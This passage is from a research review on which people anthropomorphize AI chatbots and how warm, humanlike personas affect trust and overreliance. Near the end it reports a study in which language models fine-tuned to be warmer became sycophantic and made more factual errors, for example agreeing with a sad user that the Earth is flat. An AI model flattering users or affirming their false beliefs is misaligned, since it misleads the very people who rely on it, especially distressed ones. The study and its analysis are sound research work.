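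Some details look like overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in one sample. The larger model gives a sizeable negative coefficient to identifying as lesbian, but only 4% of all participants identified as gay or lesbian, which would be about three people in the Replika group. Better social health also strongly predicts more anthropomorphism in this model, although the researchers found no significant link between the two when they tested it directly.

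The other model used LASSO, a method that shrinks every coefficient towards zero and drops predictors that contribute little. The researchers chose how much to shrink by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts people it was not fitted to. They fitted the model to nine tenths of the participants, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used as the test. Even 35% may be slightly too high, since nobody has yet tried the model on a new sample or a different chatbot.

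Five of the six predictors concern AI. People anthropomorphized Replika more if they had a positive attitude to AI, both for themselves and for society, and if they already believed that AI has agency or consciousness. They did so less if they thought AI was bad for society. The desire to connect was the only predictor unrelated to AI that was retained, and it had the smallest coefficient (0.03, against 0.25 for a positive personal attitude). The result is slightly circular, because someone who thinks AI in general is conscious will probably agree that Replika is. That hardly matters for prediction, and a few questions about AI, asked in advance, may be more useful than a long questionnaire about things such as cheetahs and mountains.

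Explaining 35% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. A company that used such a model to split its users into a more and a less anthropomorphizing half would place about 70% of them correctly, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Using only the desire to connect, which has a correlation of 0.40, it would place about 63% correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In the second invented example above, with equal numbers of both types, 70% accuracy would raise the average from 69 correct decisions to 70.2, while perfect sorting would raise it to 72. Even this small gain assumes that the people who see a chatbot as most human are also the ones a warm persona harms.

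### Autistic traits

Evidence is mixed on whether autistic people anthropomorphize less than others. In some experiments they describe animated shapes in more mechanical terms than other people do, as one might expect given that they often find it harder to read other people's mental states. Questionnaires give the opposite result. Clutterbuck and colleagues recount that White and Remington compared 350 autistic and non-autistic adults in 2019 and found that the autistic adults scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on present anthropomorphism, but no higher on anthropomorphism they remembered from childhood.

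The two results can both be true. Clutterbuck and colleagues suggest that autistic people may attribute mental states at least as often as others do, but less accurately. Accuracy matters when the target is a person, but it doesn't apply when the target is an object without feelings, such as a pen.

In a sample of 492 British adults, autistic traits explained only 1–2% of the variation in anthropomorphism after adjusting for age and sex. With an improved nine-item questionnaire, the figure was about 1%, and the difference between people above and below the clinical cut-off for autistic traits was no longer significant. Sex was a better predictor, explaining 3–4% of the variation in total scores, with women scoring higher. Most of that difference came from memories of childhood toys.

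Gao and colleagues found a stronger link in China. Among 685 adults, autistic traits correlated with present anthropomorphism (0.27) but not with childhood anthropomorphism. Among 254 students who completed a longer and more reliable questionnaire on autistic traits, the correlation with present anthropomorphism was 0.46. Among 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14, autistic traits did not predict present anthropomorphism (0.04). After the researchers controlled for loneliness and popularity with classmates, adolescents with more autistic traits reported less anthropomorphism in childhood. Gao and colleagues suggest that the tendency may develop later in people with many autistic traits and then persist into adulthood. However, parents rated the adolescents' autistic traits, whereas the adults rated their own, so the two age groups are not strictly comparable.

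A common explanation is that autistic people anthropomorphize to make up for missing company. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* takes this view and adds that anthropomorphism may reduce uncertainty, which would involve both motives in the three-factor theory. But Gao and colleagues found that loneliness accounted for only about a fifth of the link between autism and anthropomorphism in adults. The students who described themselves as socially aloof also did not score higher on present anthropomorphism, while those who had trouble with the give and take of conversation scored much higher.

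These findings do not show how autistic users respond to a friendly chatbot. A company that used them to justify giving autistic users a less friendly persona would be relying on a small average difference in how people feel about objects such as printers. Gao and colleagues also note that some autistic people find it distressing to feel that devices or the weather are acting against them.

### Personality, thinking style and technical knowledge

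Broad personality traits have predicted anthropomorphism poorly. In Guingrich and Graziano's larger model, people who were less extraverted, had lower self-esteem or felt less socially competent anthropomorphized Replika more, but all three traits dropped out of the LASSO model. Introverts may be somewhat more likely to see a chatbot as human, but 78 people are too few to establish this. Xiao and colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in free will also tended to believe in supernatural beings and anthropomorphize them more, but this finding has no obvious bearing on chatbots.

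The three-factor theory predicts that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, will anthropomorphize less. But in studies of robots and other embodied technologies, these people tend to see the technologies as more sociable. They can, however, judge a robot to be sociable without believing that it has a mind.

Technical knowledge should also reduce anthropomorphism, because someone who knows that a language model predicts text can explain its answers without assuming that it means them. But that knowledge rarely lets anyone predict a particular answer, so an expert who wants to do so could still end up thinking in terms of intentions. Guingrich and Graziano measured affinity for technology, which is closer to enthusiasm than to understanding, and found that it was not a significant predictor in either model.

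### The predictors compared

The table leaves out age and culture, which also predict anthropomorphism. "More" means that people with a higher level of the predictor anthropomorphize more.

| Predictor | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to predict and control | More | Varies by experiment | Fairly good for gadgets and robots; untested here with chatbots |
| Loneliness | Unclear | 0.03 with Replika; 0.22 with devices and weather | Mixed; the largest replication found weak-to-no support |
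| Attachment anxiety | More | Larger than loneliness in the same sample | Moderate; 178 people rating gadgets, and a similar result for fear of rejection |
| Desire to connect | More | 0.40 | One study, 78 users of one chatbot |
| Positive attitudes to AI and belief in its agency or consciousness | More | Main part of a model explaining 35% of variation | Cross-validated in the same 78 users; no new sample |
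| Autistic traits in adults | More | 1–2% of variation in Britain; correlation of 0.27 in China | Several samples, but mostly about awkward devices |
| Autistic traits in adolescents | None found | 0.04 | One sample of 145 |
| Being female | More | 3–4% of variation, mostly from childhood memories | One large British sample |
| Extraversion and self-esteem | Less | Dropped from the LASSO model | Weak |
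| Need for cognition | Less in theory, mixed in practice | Unknown | Weak |
| Technical knowledge | Less in theory | Unknown | Very little direct evidence |

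## Differences by country, age and generation

A company usually knows a new user's country and language and can ask for their age, but it doesn't yet know how much they want companionship or what they believe about AI. Country and age would therefore be the easiest traits to use when fitting a persona to a user. Using them would help only if they change the persona's effect, and not just how people react to chatbots on average.

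### One chatbot in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports two experiments that Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues ran at Google Research. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They talked for four to five minutes about everyday matters such as favourite foods, then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

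About 68% chose 4 or 5. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate a gap. Ratings also tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but with so few countries this correlation (0.52) was not statistically significant.

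Ratings varied far more within each group of countries than between the two groups. Based on the reported averages and spreads, country group accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings. A company that used country group to guess whether a user's rating fell in the upper or lower half would be right about 61% of the time, close to the 63% it could expect from asking Replika users about their desire to connect.

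The ratings of perceived humanlikeness could differ between countries for reasons other than people's readiness to see minds in machines. For example, GPT-4o may have written more natural Portuguese than Korean. People in some countries may also pick higher numbers on any scale, a problem that the IDAQ's control questions address.

Ratings did not differ significantly between women and men or between heavy and light users of AI. They rose with age until about 48 and then fell. On the fitted curve, the rating for a 20-year-old is about half a point lower than for a 48-year-old, and the rating for a 70-year-old is about 0.3 points lower. If the estimate does not adjust for country, part of the fall could reflect where the older participants lived, because Germany, Japan and South Korea have old populations and gave low ratings.

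### What people notice about a chatbot

Participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common answer was the flow of the conversation (32.1%), followed by how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%), its response speed (22.5%) and its authenticity (18.4%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul.

Yet 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it on a five-point scale. It seems unlikely that so many held a considered view about machine consciousness when almost nobody brought it up themselves. Some may have taken "conscious" to mean alert or responsive, and the word may have slightly different meanings in the survey's eight languages. A company that wants to know who will respond to a humanlike persona may therefore learn little from asking users whether chatbots are conscious.

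The percentages for the open answers are rough. A Gemini model sorted the answers into 38 categories. When two researchers independently sorted a sample by hand, their average agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, sorting errors alone could not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 32.1% and 0.5%.

### A more humanlike chatbot in six countries

For the second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues turned the features people had noticed into instructions for GPT-4o. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and varied two sets of features separately.

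| Set of features | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Quick, even replies in a neutral tone; a robot emoji | Replies of varying speed and length, with slang and emojis; a human emoji and a local first name |
| Conversational sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, with social follow-up questions and a manner adapted to the user |

This produced four chatbots, and about 600 people talked to each. Participants rated the chatbot that was high on both sets as more humanlike than the one that was low on both, by 0.386 points, or about a third of a standard deviation.

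They then played a trust game. Each participant received 100 points, convertible into real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. People who had talked to the most humanlike chatbot sent almost the same number as those who had talked to the least humanlike one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, ruled out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

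In the game, the researchers told people that a chatbot wanted to maximize its own points, then measured whether they expected it to share money. The results don't show whether people would accept a wrong answer from it.

Users sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the humanlike chatbot than to the least humanlike version. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, so users may partly have been responding to the extra text.

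### Brazil and Japan

An average effect of zero on trust could result from opposite effects in different people. With the humanlike design, Brazilian participants were more willing to use the chatbot again, wrote more, were more inclined to see it as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, one of the humanlike versions made participants less willing to use the chatbot again and less inclined to see it as a friend, and they said they trusted it less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that developers and regulators should abandon one-size-fits-all approaches.

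The Japanese result is narrower than this conclusion suggests. It comes from the version with humanlike design characteristics but low sociability, a chatbot that had a human name and used slang and pauses but kept to the facts. The result therefore doesn't show that Japanese users dislike warmth. The researchers suspect that people who are used to humanlike machines are quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. A simpler explanation may be that Japanese verb forms signal politeness, so an instruction to write casually could make a chatbot seem rude to a stranger in a way that it would not in English.

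The statistical evidence for a difference between countries is also incomplete. The researchers ran a separate regression in each country, with about 100 people per version, and did not report a test of whether the design's effect differed between countries. They compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, giving 108 estimates. About five would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

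Opposite effects are better evidence of a difference between groups than the result in *CompanionSim*, where one group showed a significant effect and the other did not. If Brazil and Japan had significant effects in opposite directions for the same version and outcome, the difference between them would be significant too. But picking the two most contrasting of six countries after seeing the results will overstate the contrast. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say they do not support definitive conclusions about single countries. They never formally registered their plan for this experiment because of an upload error.

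Confirming a difference between countries would not settle which persona each country should get. Seeing a chatbot as a friend and wanting to use it again are good for the company but may not be good for the user. If a humanlike persona made Brazilians more attached to a chatbot without otherwise helping them, that could be a reason to give them a less humanlike one.

The setting also limits the conclusions. Participants had text conversations of a few minutes about harmless topics, with a model much weaker than some released since. People who consult an assistant about an illness, or use it daily for months, might react quite differently. For now, the results are a good reason to test a default persona in several countries before releasing it, but they are weak evidence for designing a separate persona for each country.

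### Religion, robots and other explanations

The result in Japan is the opposite of the one predicted by a popular theory that Japanese people accept humanlike machines more readily because the Shinto tradition recognizes souls in inanimate objects. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* adds that Japanese media have often portrayed robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy as heroes.

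The theory may fail because it treats animism as a form of anthropomorphism. Spatola and colleagues define animism as the belief that living beings, objects and natural elements share an essence, which need not be a human one. Someone could believe that a machine has a spirit without finding it humanlike or wanting it to imitate a person. In a second experiment, they found that Western participants' view of a robot's mind depended more on how close they placed robots to the category "human", while East Asian participants' view depended more on whether they explained the robot's behaviour in mental terms. If the same holds for chatbots, a human name and emoji may influence East Asian users' view of a chatbot's mind less than replies that make sense as the product of thought.

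People can also treat a machine fairly without finding it especially human. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study, all of whom played economic games with a human or an AI partner. The Americans cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Yet in the ten-country study, Japan was among the countries that rated GPT-4o as less humanlike. Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea had more exposure to robots than people in Western countries but viewed robots less positively, possibly because they had more realistic expectations.

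These results vary within Asia and within the West, so a division into East and West describes them badly. Adults in China and India score higher on the IDAQ than Americans do, according to a study cited in *Imagining Others' Minds*. The ten-country study also found high ratings in India, but ratings in Japan and South Korea were more like those in the United States and Germany. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) compares seven countries on the use of chatbots for emotional support. People in Britain and the United States used them more, trusted them more and saw more benefit in them than people in mainland Europe, and the Dutch scored lowest on all three.

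Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, nonetheless found a cultural difference when they combined the results of 40 publications on chatbots. Perceived humanlikeness was more closely linked to trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and the link was weaker in more individualistic countries. But the analysis combined correlations between how humanlike people found a chatbot and how much they trusted it, so it doesn't establish that a more humanlike persona would raise trust more in the East. People who already trust a chatbot may come to see it as more human, and this may happen more in some cultures than in others. The only experiment here that varied the persona in Japan found lower self-reported trust in one version.

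### Four generations of Americans

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) formally tested the interaction with age in 1,485 American adults from four generations: Gen Z (aged 18–26), Millennials (27–42), Gen X (43–57) and Baby Boomers (58–77). Participants clicked to send 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what they believed was a language model. The answers were fixed and accurate, and began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

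Gen Z anthropomorphized the system least, scoring about 1.6 points lower than Baby Boomers on a scale with a maximum of 25. Millennials scored almost the same as Baby Boomers. Adding the voice raised the score by only about half a point, roughly a third of the gap between Gen Z and Baby Boomers. The first-person wording had no detectable effect, perhaps because people stopped reading a phrase that introduced all 20 answers.

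In the equation above, the differences between generations correspond to b2. The interaction, b3, was not significant for either the voice or the wording. On this evidence, a company has no reason to vary voice settings by generation to control how human an assistant seems. But with about 370 people in each generation, the test could easily have missed a voice effect that was twice as large in one generation as on average.

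Seeing the system as more human did not always go with believing it. Baby Boomers had above-average anthropomorphism scores but, like Gen Z, rated the answers as less accurate than average. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication against another source, but less likely to check answers about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people check health answers more because they are more likely to have a health condition and take several medicines. It would therefore be wrong to assume that older users are too trusting about health and medication, where mistakes are most dangerous.

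### Comparing the two age patterns

In the ten-country study, perceived humanlikeness peaked at about age 48 and then declined, whereas in the American study Baby Boomers scored as high as any group. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because on the ten-country curve a 67-year-old (the average age of the Baby Boomers) would rate the chatbot about 0.2 points below the peak but still about 0.2 points above a 22-year-old (the average age of the Gen Z participants). In both studies, the youngest adults saw the least humanity in a chatbot. The studies differ on whether the tendency declines late in life, but the cause is hard to identify because they also differ in many other ways. One used real conversations in ten countries, and the other used fixed answers in one country.

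Neither study can separate age from generation. The age brackets in the American study imply that participants answered in about 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Gen Z may be sceptical because they grew up with the internet, in which case they may stay sceptical as they get older. But if young adults are sceptical in any period, today's Gen Z will grow out of it and the next generation will be sceptical when they reach that age. Cohn and colleagues compared statistical models based on generation with models based on age in years. Generation fitted the total score slightly better, but age fitted the single rating of humanlikeness clearly better. Even a better fit for generation wouldn't show that generation explains the differences, because four separate categories can match any uneven pattern, whatever its cause.

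### Older adults and adolescents

Several studies that Cohn and colleagues review also found that older adults respond more warmly to humanlike technology. In one, people aged 54–72 were more likely than people aged 20–38 to think synthetic voices sounded human. In another, a virtual assistant that showed emotion through nonverbal behaviour seemed more empathetic and trustworthy to older adults than to young adults. But there is also evidence that younger people trust voice assistants more and are more comfortable with chatbots storing their data.

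In one of the reviewed studies, people aged 65–80 were more accepting of a voice assistant when it used informal language, while formality had no significant effect on people aged 50–64. Age could moderate the effect of formality, but the evidence is again a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other. The study also measured acceptance, not how well people used the assistant.

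For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. They all read two short conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. The relational chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. The other was supportive but said that AI has no feelings. The adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for humanlikeness (4.03 against 3.30 out of 5), emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and trust (3.95 against 3.64).

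The researchers conclude that the adolescents found both chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not significant in their statistical model. But the raw gap (4.29 against 3.88) was larger than the gap in trust, so the result doesn't establish that a chatbot can drop the relational style without seeming less helpful to this age group.

Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% of adolescents and 53.4% of parents preferred the relational chatbot. Only 13.8% of adolescents preferred the more transparent one, compared with 28.8% of parents. Age alone may not explain the difference. Parents may be more cautious when choosing for a child, and Kim and colleagues are inconsistent about whether parents were asked to choose for their child or for themselves.

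It would be wrong to assume that these adolescents share the scepticism of Gen Z adults. Within the sample, younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did (the correlation between age and trust was −0.15). People might be more ready to see a chatbot as human in early adolescence and middle age than in early adulthood, but no single study here covers all those ages with the same chatbot and questions.

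These results also bear on whether adolescents can choose a suitable persona for themselves. Parents of those who preferred the relational chatbot reported worse family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also reported more stress and anxiety themselves. The size of these differences is uncertain, because only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot and all the participants had only read one conversation with each. But if the pattern holds in actual use, more anxious adolescents given a menu of personas would tend to choose the chatbot that feels closest and most human.

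## Trust and overreliance

How close people feel to a chatbot may not predict whether they check its answers. The adolescents in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the relational chatbot higher on trust, but nobody tested whether they would believe a wrong answer. Much of the worry about humanlike assistants concerns wrong answers, so trust ratings can only partly show whether a warm persona is harmful, or to whom.

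### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate three things that researchers often call "trust". Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the system, for example that it is competent or honest. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to the system. Trusting behaviour, or reliance, is what people do, such as changing an answer on the system's advice. People may rely on a system more or less than their trust in it would suggest. In a cross-cultural study they describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements by about the same amount after advice from either.

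Whether reliance is good depends on whether the answer is right. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong and that the user should have rejected. For one user, it can be calculated as a fraction:

Overreliance = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers shown

Suppose two users, Mira and Tom, both rate their trust in an assistant at 6 out of 7. Both see the same 50 answers, 40 right and 10 wrong.

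| Invented user | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 38 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 20% |
| Tom | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 80% |

Mira makes 46 good decisions, accepting 38 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. Tom accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so he makes only 34 good decisions. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of accepted answers would show this difference.

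A cooler persona might not help Tom. If it led him to accept only half of the answers, right and wrong alike, his overreliance would fall to 50%, but his good decisions would also fall, from 34 to 25. To help Tom, a persona has to make him better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an experiment that reports only overreliance might not show whether it does.

The fraction also counts cases in which the user already believed the wrong answer and the assistant didn't change it. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and record whether they switch.

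### From a humanlike manner to an accepted answer

The usual account is that a humanlike manner makes an assistant seem warm and competent, which leads people to trust it and, because they trust it, to accept its advice. The evidence is better for the first step than for the later ones.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. About half of the participants used versions that differed in warmth and competence. Competence was the main influence on trust. Raising it from minimal to medium increased trust by about 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in warmth increased trust by 0.5. Going from medium to maximal warmth had no significant effect. Participants also judged the warmer versions slightly more competent, which may explain some of warmth's effect on trust.

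For the other participants, the chatbot varied in empathy. Trust rose by about 0.5 points when the chatbot showed more understanding of what the user was thinking or feeling. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, people found it more human but did not trust it significantly more. A company could probably remove simulated emotion from an assistant without losing much trust, as long as the assistant still showed that it understood the user.

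The conversation topic had a similar effect. People found the chatbot more human when they discussed relationships or lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history (4.09 versus 3.32 in the warmth and competence group), but they did not trust it significantly more.

Kern (2025), in *Conversing with chatbots*, describes another experiment in which a chatbot seemed more human but was not trusted significantly more overall. Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram showed people sample conversations with an imaginary chatbot. When it used the user's name and referred to earlier conversations, people thought it more benevolent and competent, and were more willing to use it and share personal information with it. A persona could therefore affect privacy even if it doesn't affect trust.

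Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran a much larger test in which they asked 1,256 people to seek investment advice from a simulated financial adviser. The adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot code, and a human or machinelike writing style. The human style raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the human photo by 0.20, while the name made no difference. None of these cues significantly changed trust, alone or in combination. The six-country trust game gave a similar result.

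Yet people who saw the financial adviser as more human trusted it more. Perceived humanness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust (in its competence and reliability) and at 0.59 with affective trust (in its care and goodwill). Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems.

That is possible, but the effect would be tiny. In their model, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness goes with about 0.22 points of cognitive trust. A more human writing style would raise cognitive trust by about 0.06 points (0.29 × 0.22), which is too little for even this experiment to detect reliably. The correlation could also arise because trust increases perceived humanlikeness, or because some people choose high numbers on every scale.

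### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

Seeing a chatbot as intelligent and seeing it as capable of feeling may have opposite effects on whether people take its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants then saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. They also rated how capable they thought ChatGPT was of consciousness, ten states related to intelligence (such as memory and planning) and ten related to experience (such as fear and happiness).

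People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more capacity for experience to it did so slightly less often. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had a weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link. But people who thought ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (0.25). A company that screened users with a trust questionnaire might therefore treat these people as unusually likely to accept ChatGPT's mistakes, although they were no more likely to follow its advice in this study.

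Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased, which would make people doubt its facts. They add that the result might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem relevant. The experiment involved no persona, since "ChatGPT's choice" was only the name of a country. It therefore shows how people's beliefs about ChatGPT are related to whether they take its advice, but not how a warmer ChatGPT would affect those beliefs or their use of its advice.

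Taking more advice also did not mean making better decisions. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the participants' own first answers. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was about as accurate as the participants, it was wrong about half the time when it contradicted them. Participants switched answers 58% of the time when the advice contradicted them, and their accuracy barely changed, to 63.1%. These averages imply that they accepted roughly 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice that contradicted them. On the whole, they behaved like Tom. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent probably accepted more of both right and wrong advice.

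These were existing beliefs, but beliefs about AI can also change in a few minutes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. A second experiment with 604 people replicated this and also measured reliance on factual answers. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

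This is closer to what Tom needs, because the video made people warier of answers with a visible sign of error. It also suggests that explaining what a language model is could reduce some overreliance without changing the persona. The benefit may not extend to wrong answers that are consistent and fluent, which are harder to spot.

### When the adviser is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave people wrong advice in conversation. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. After each discussion, participants learned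 which answer was correct.

In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the participant on a question the participant had felt unsure about. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, 96% of participants accepted it if the adviser had been right in all four earlier discussions, compared with 71% if it had been right in two. The groups had only 24 and 21 people, but the results suggest that a good record can increase overreliance when the adviser is later wrong.

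Advisers that had been wrong in all four earlier discussions still persuaded 61% of people in the fifth, counting both right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. People had noticed the errors, rating their frequency at 5.6 out of 7.

People did worse without feedback. When they got none, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time across the experiments, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Everyday use often resembles the no-feedback condition, because people tend to ask about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right.

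Jones and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition resisted persuasion best, and that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists low need for cognition as a cause of overreliance, and says that task expertise and a disposition to trust influence how much people initially rely on AI.

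The study does not show that people who dislike effortful thinking need a less flattering assistant. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so the model may have flattered people who were already starting to agree with it. The result for need for cognition also does not show that changing the persona would help one group more than another. Resisting persuasion is not always an advantage either, since someone who resists every adviser also rejects good advice.

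### Which studies test a moderator?

Most of these findings show that some people rely on AI more than others (b2 in the equation above), not that a persona affects them differently (b3). The table includes two studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Personal characteristic | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Beliefs about ChatGPT's mind | Correlation with taking advice | More advice taken with intelligence, slightly less with experience |
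| Jones and colleagues | Need for cognition | Link with resistance to persuasion | High scorers resisted more |
| Basoah and colleagues | IDAQ score | Link with reliance | None found |
| Cohn and colleagues | Generation | Whether voice or wording affects some generations more | No difference found in perceived humanlikeness |
| Reani and colleagues | Self-rated financial knowledge | Whether knowledge changes the link between perceived humanlikeness and trust | Slightly weaker link with more knowledge |

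Only the last study in the table tests a moderator of trust. Each additional point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with about 0.25 more points of cognitive trust among people with little financial knowledge (one standard deviation below average) and about 0.17 more among people with a lot (one standard deviation above). Including this difference in the model raised the explained variation in cognitive trust from 16.3% to 16.8%.

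Even this doesn't establish that novices and experts need different personas, because perceived humanlikeness depends on both the persona and the person judging it. A direct test would measure whether the photo, name or writing style changed trust more in novices than in experts. The participants also rated how risky the recommendation seemed, but those ratings can't show whether they would have accepted bad advice. Overall, people who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk in its recommendation (a correlation of 0.10), although their greater cognitive trust was associated with seeing less risk.

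Reani and colleagues found that novices' trust was more closely tied to how human the adviser seemed than experts' trust was. They suggest that developers ask about users' knowledge at the start and make the adviser less warm for knowledgeable users. Experts may well prefer this, but if the aim is to prevent overreliance, this result suggests reducing warmth for novices instead.

The main analysis of the Gemini 2.0 experiment left out b3. Each participant met nine combinations of traits, so the data could in principle be used to test whether warmth raised trust more in some people than in others. However, the main statistical model allowed average trust to differ between participants but assumed that warmth had the same effect on everyone. It included no personal characteristics as moderators.

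In a 2023 preprint by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, which Colombatto and colleagues cite, reading as few as three answers from ChatGPT led people to attribute more mind to it, and their tendency to anthropomorphize moderated this increase. But the preprint's outcome was mind attribution, and in the later study, attributing feelings and consciousness did not lead people to take more advice. None of these experiments measures the tendency in advance, randomly varies a persona's warmth and then counts how many wrong answers people accept. A company would need an experiment that does all three before using the tendency to choose a persona.

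### Training a model to be warmer

A warm persona could also make the answers themselves worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama models of two sizes. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned the five models (trained the finished models further) on the rewritten conversations.

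The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model, stakes or beliefs. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees that the Earth is flat.

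| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users' anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the negative effect of warmth. Deference reduced it, which is surprising because people who look up to an AI might seem to need the most protection from a friendly one.

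The result for sadness is an interaction between persona and user, so it is a real example of b3. But the interaction arises in the model, because two users, one sad and one not, would receive different numbers of wrong answers even if they checked them equally carefully. As in the first invented example in the opening section, warmth harms everyone, so on accuracy alone it would be better to make the default more accurate for all users. Sadness is also a poor basis for a permanent setting, because a person's mood can change from day to day.

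Measuring overreliance as the share of wrong answers a user accepts would miss this harm. Suppose a user accepts half of the wrong answers. If the original model gets 15 of 100 answers wrong, whatever the user's mood, the user accepts an average of 7.5 mistakes. The warm model would get about 22 wrong, and the user would accept 11. If the user wrote sadly every time, the warm model would get about 27 wrong, and the user would accept 13 or 14. Overreliance is 50% in every case, but the number of accepted mistakes almost doubles from the first case to the last.

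Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. Warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower.

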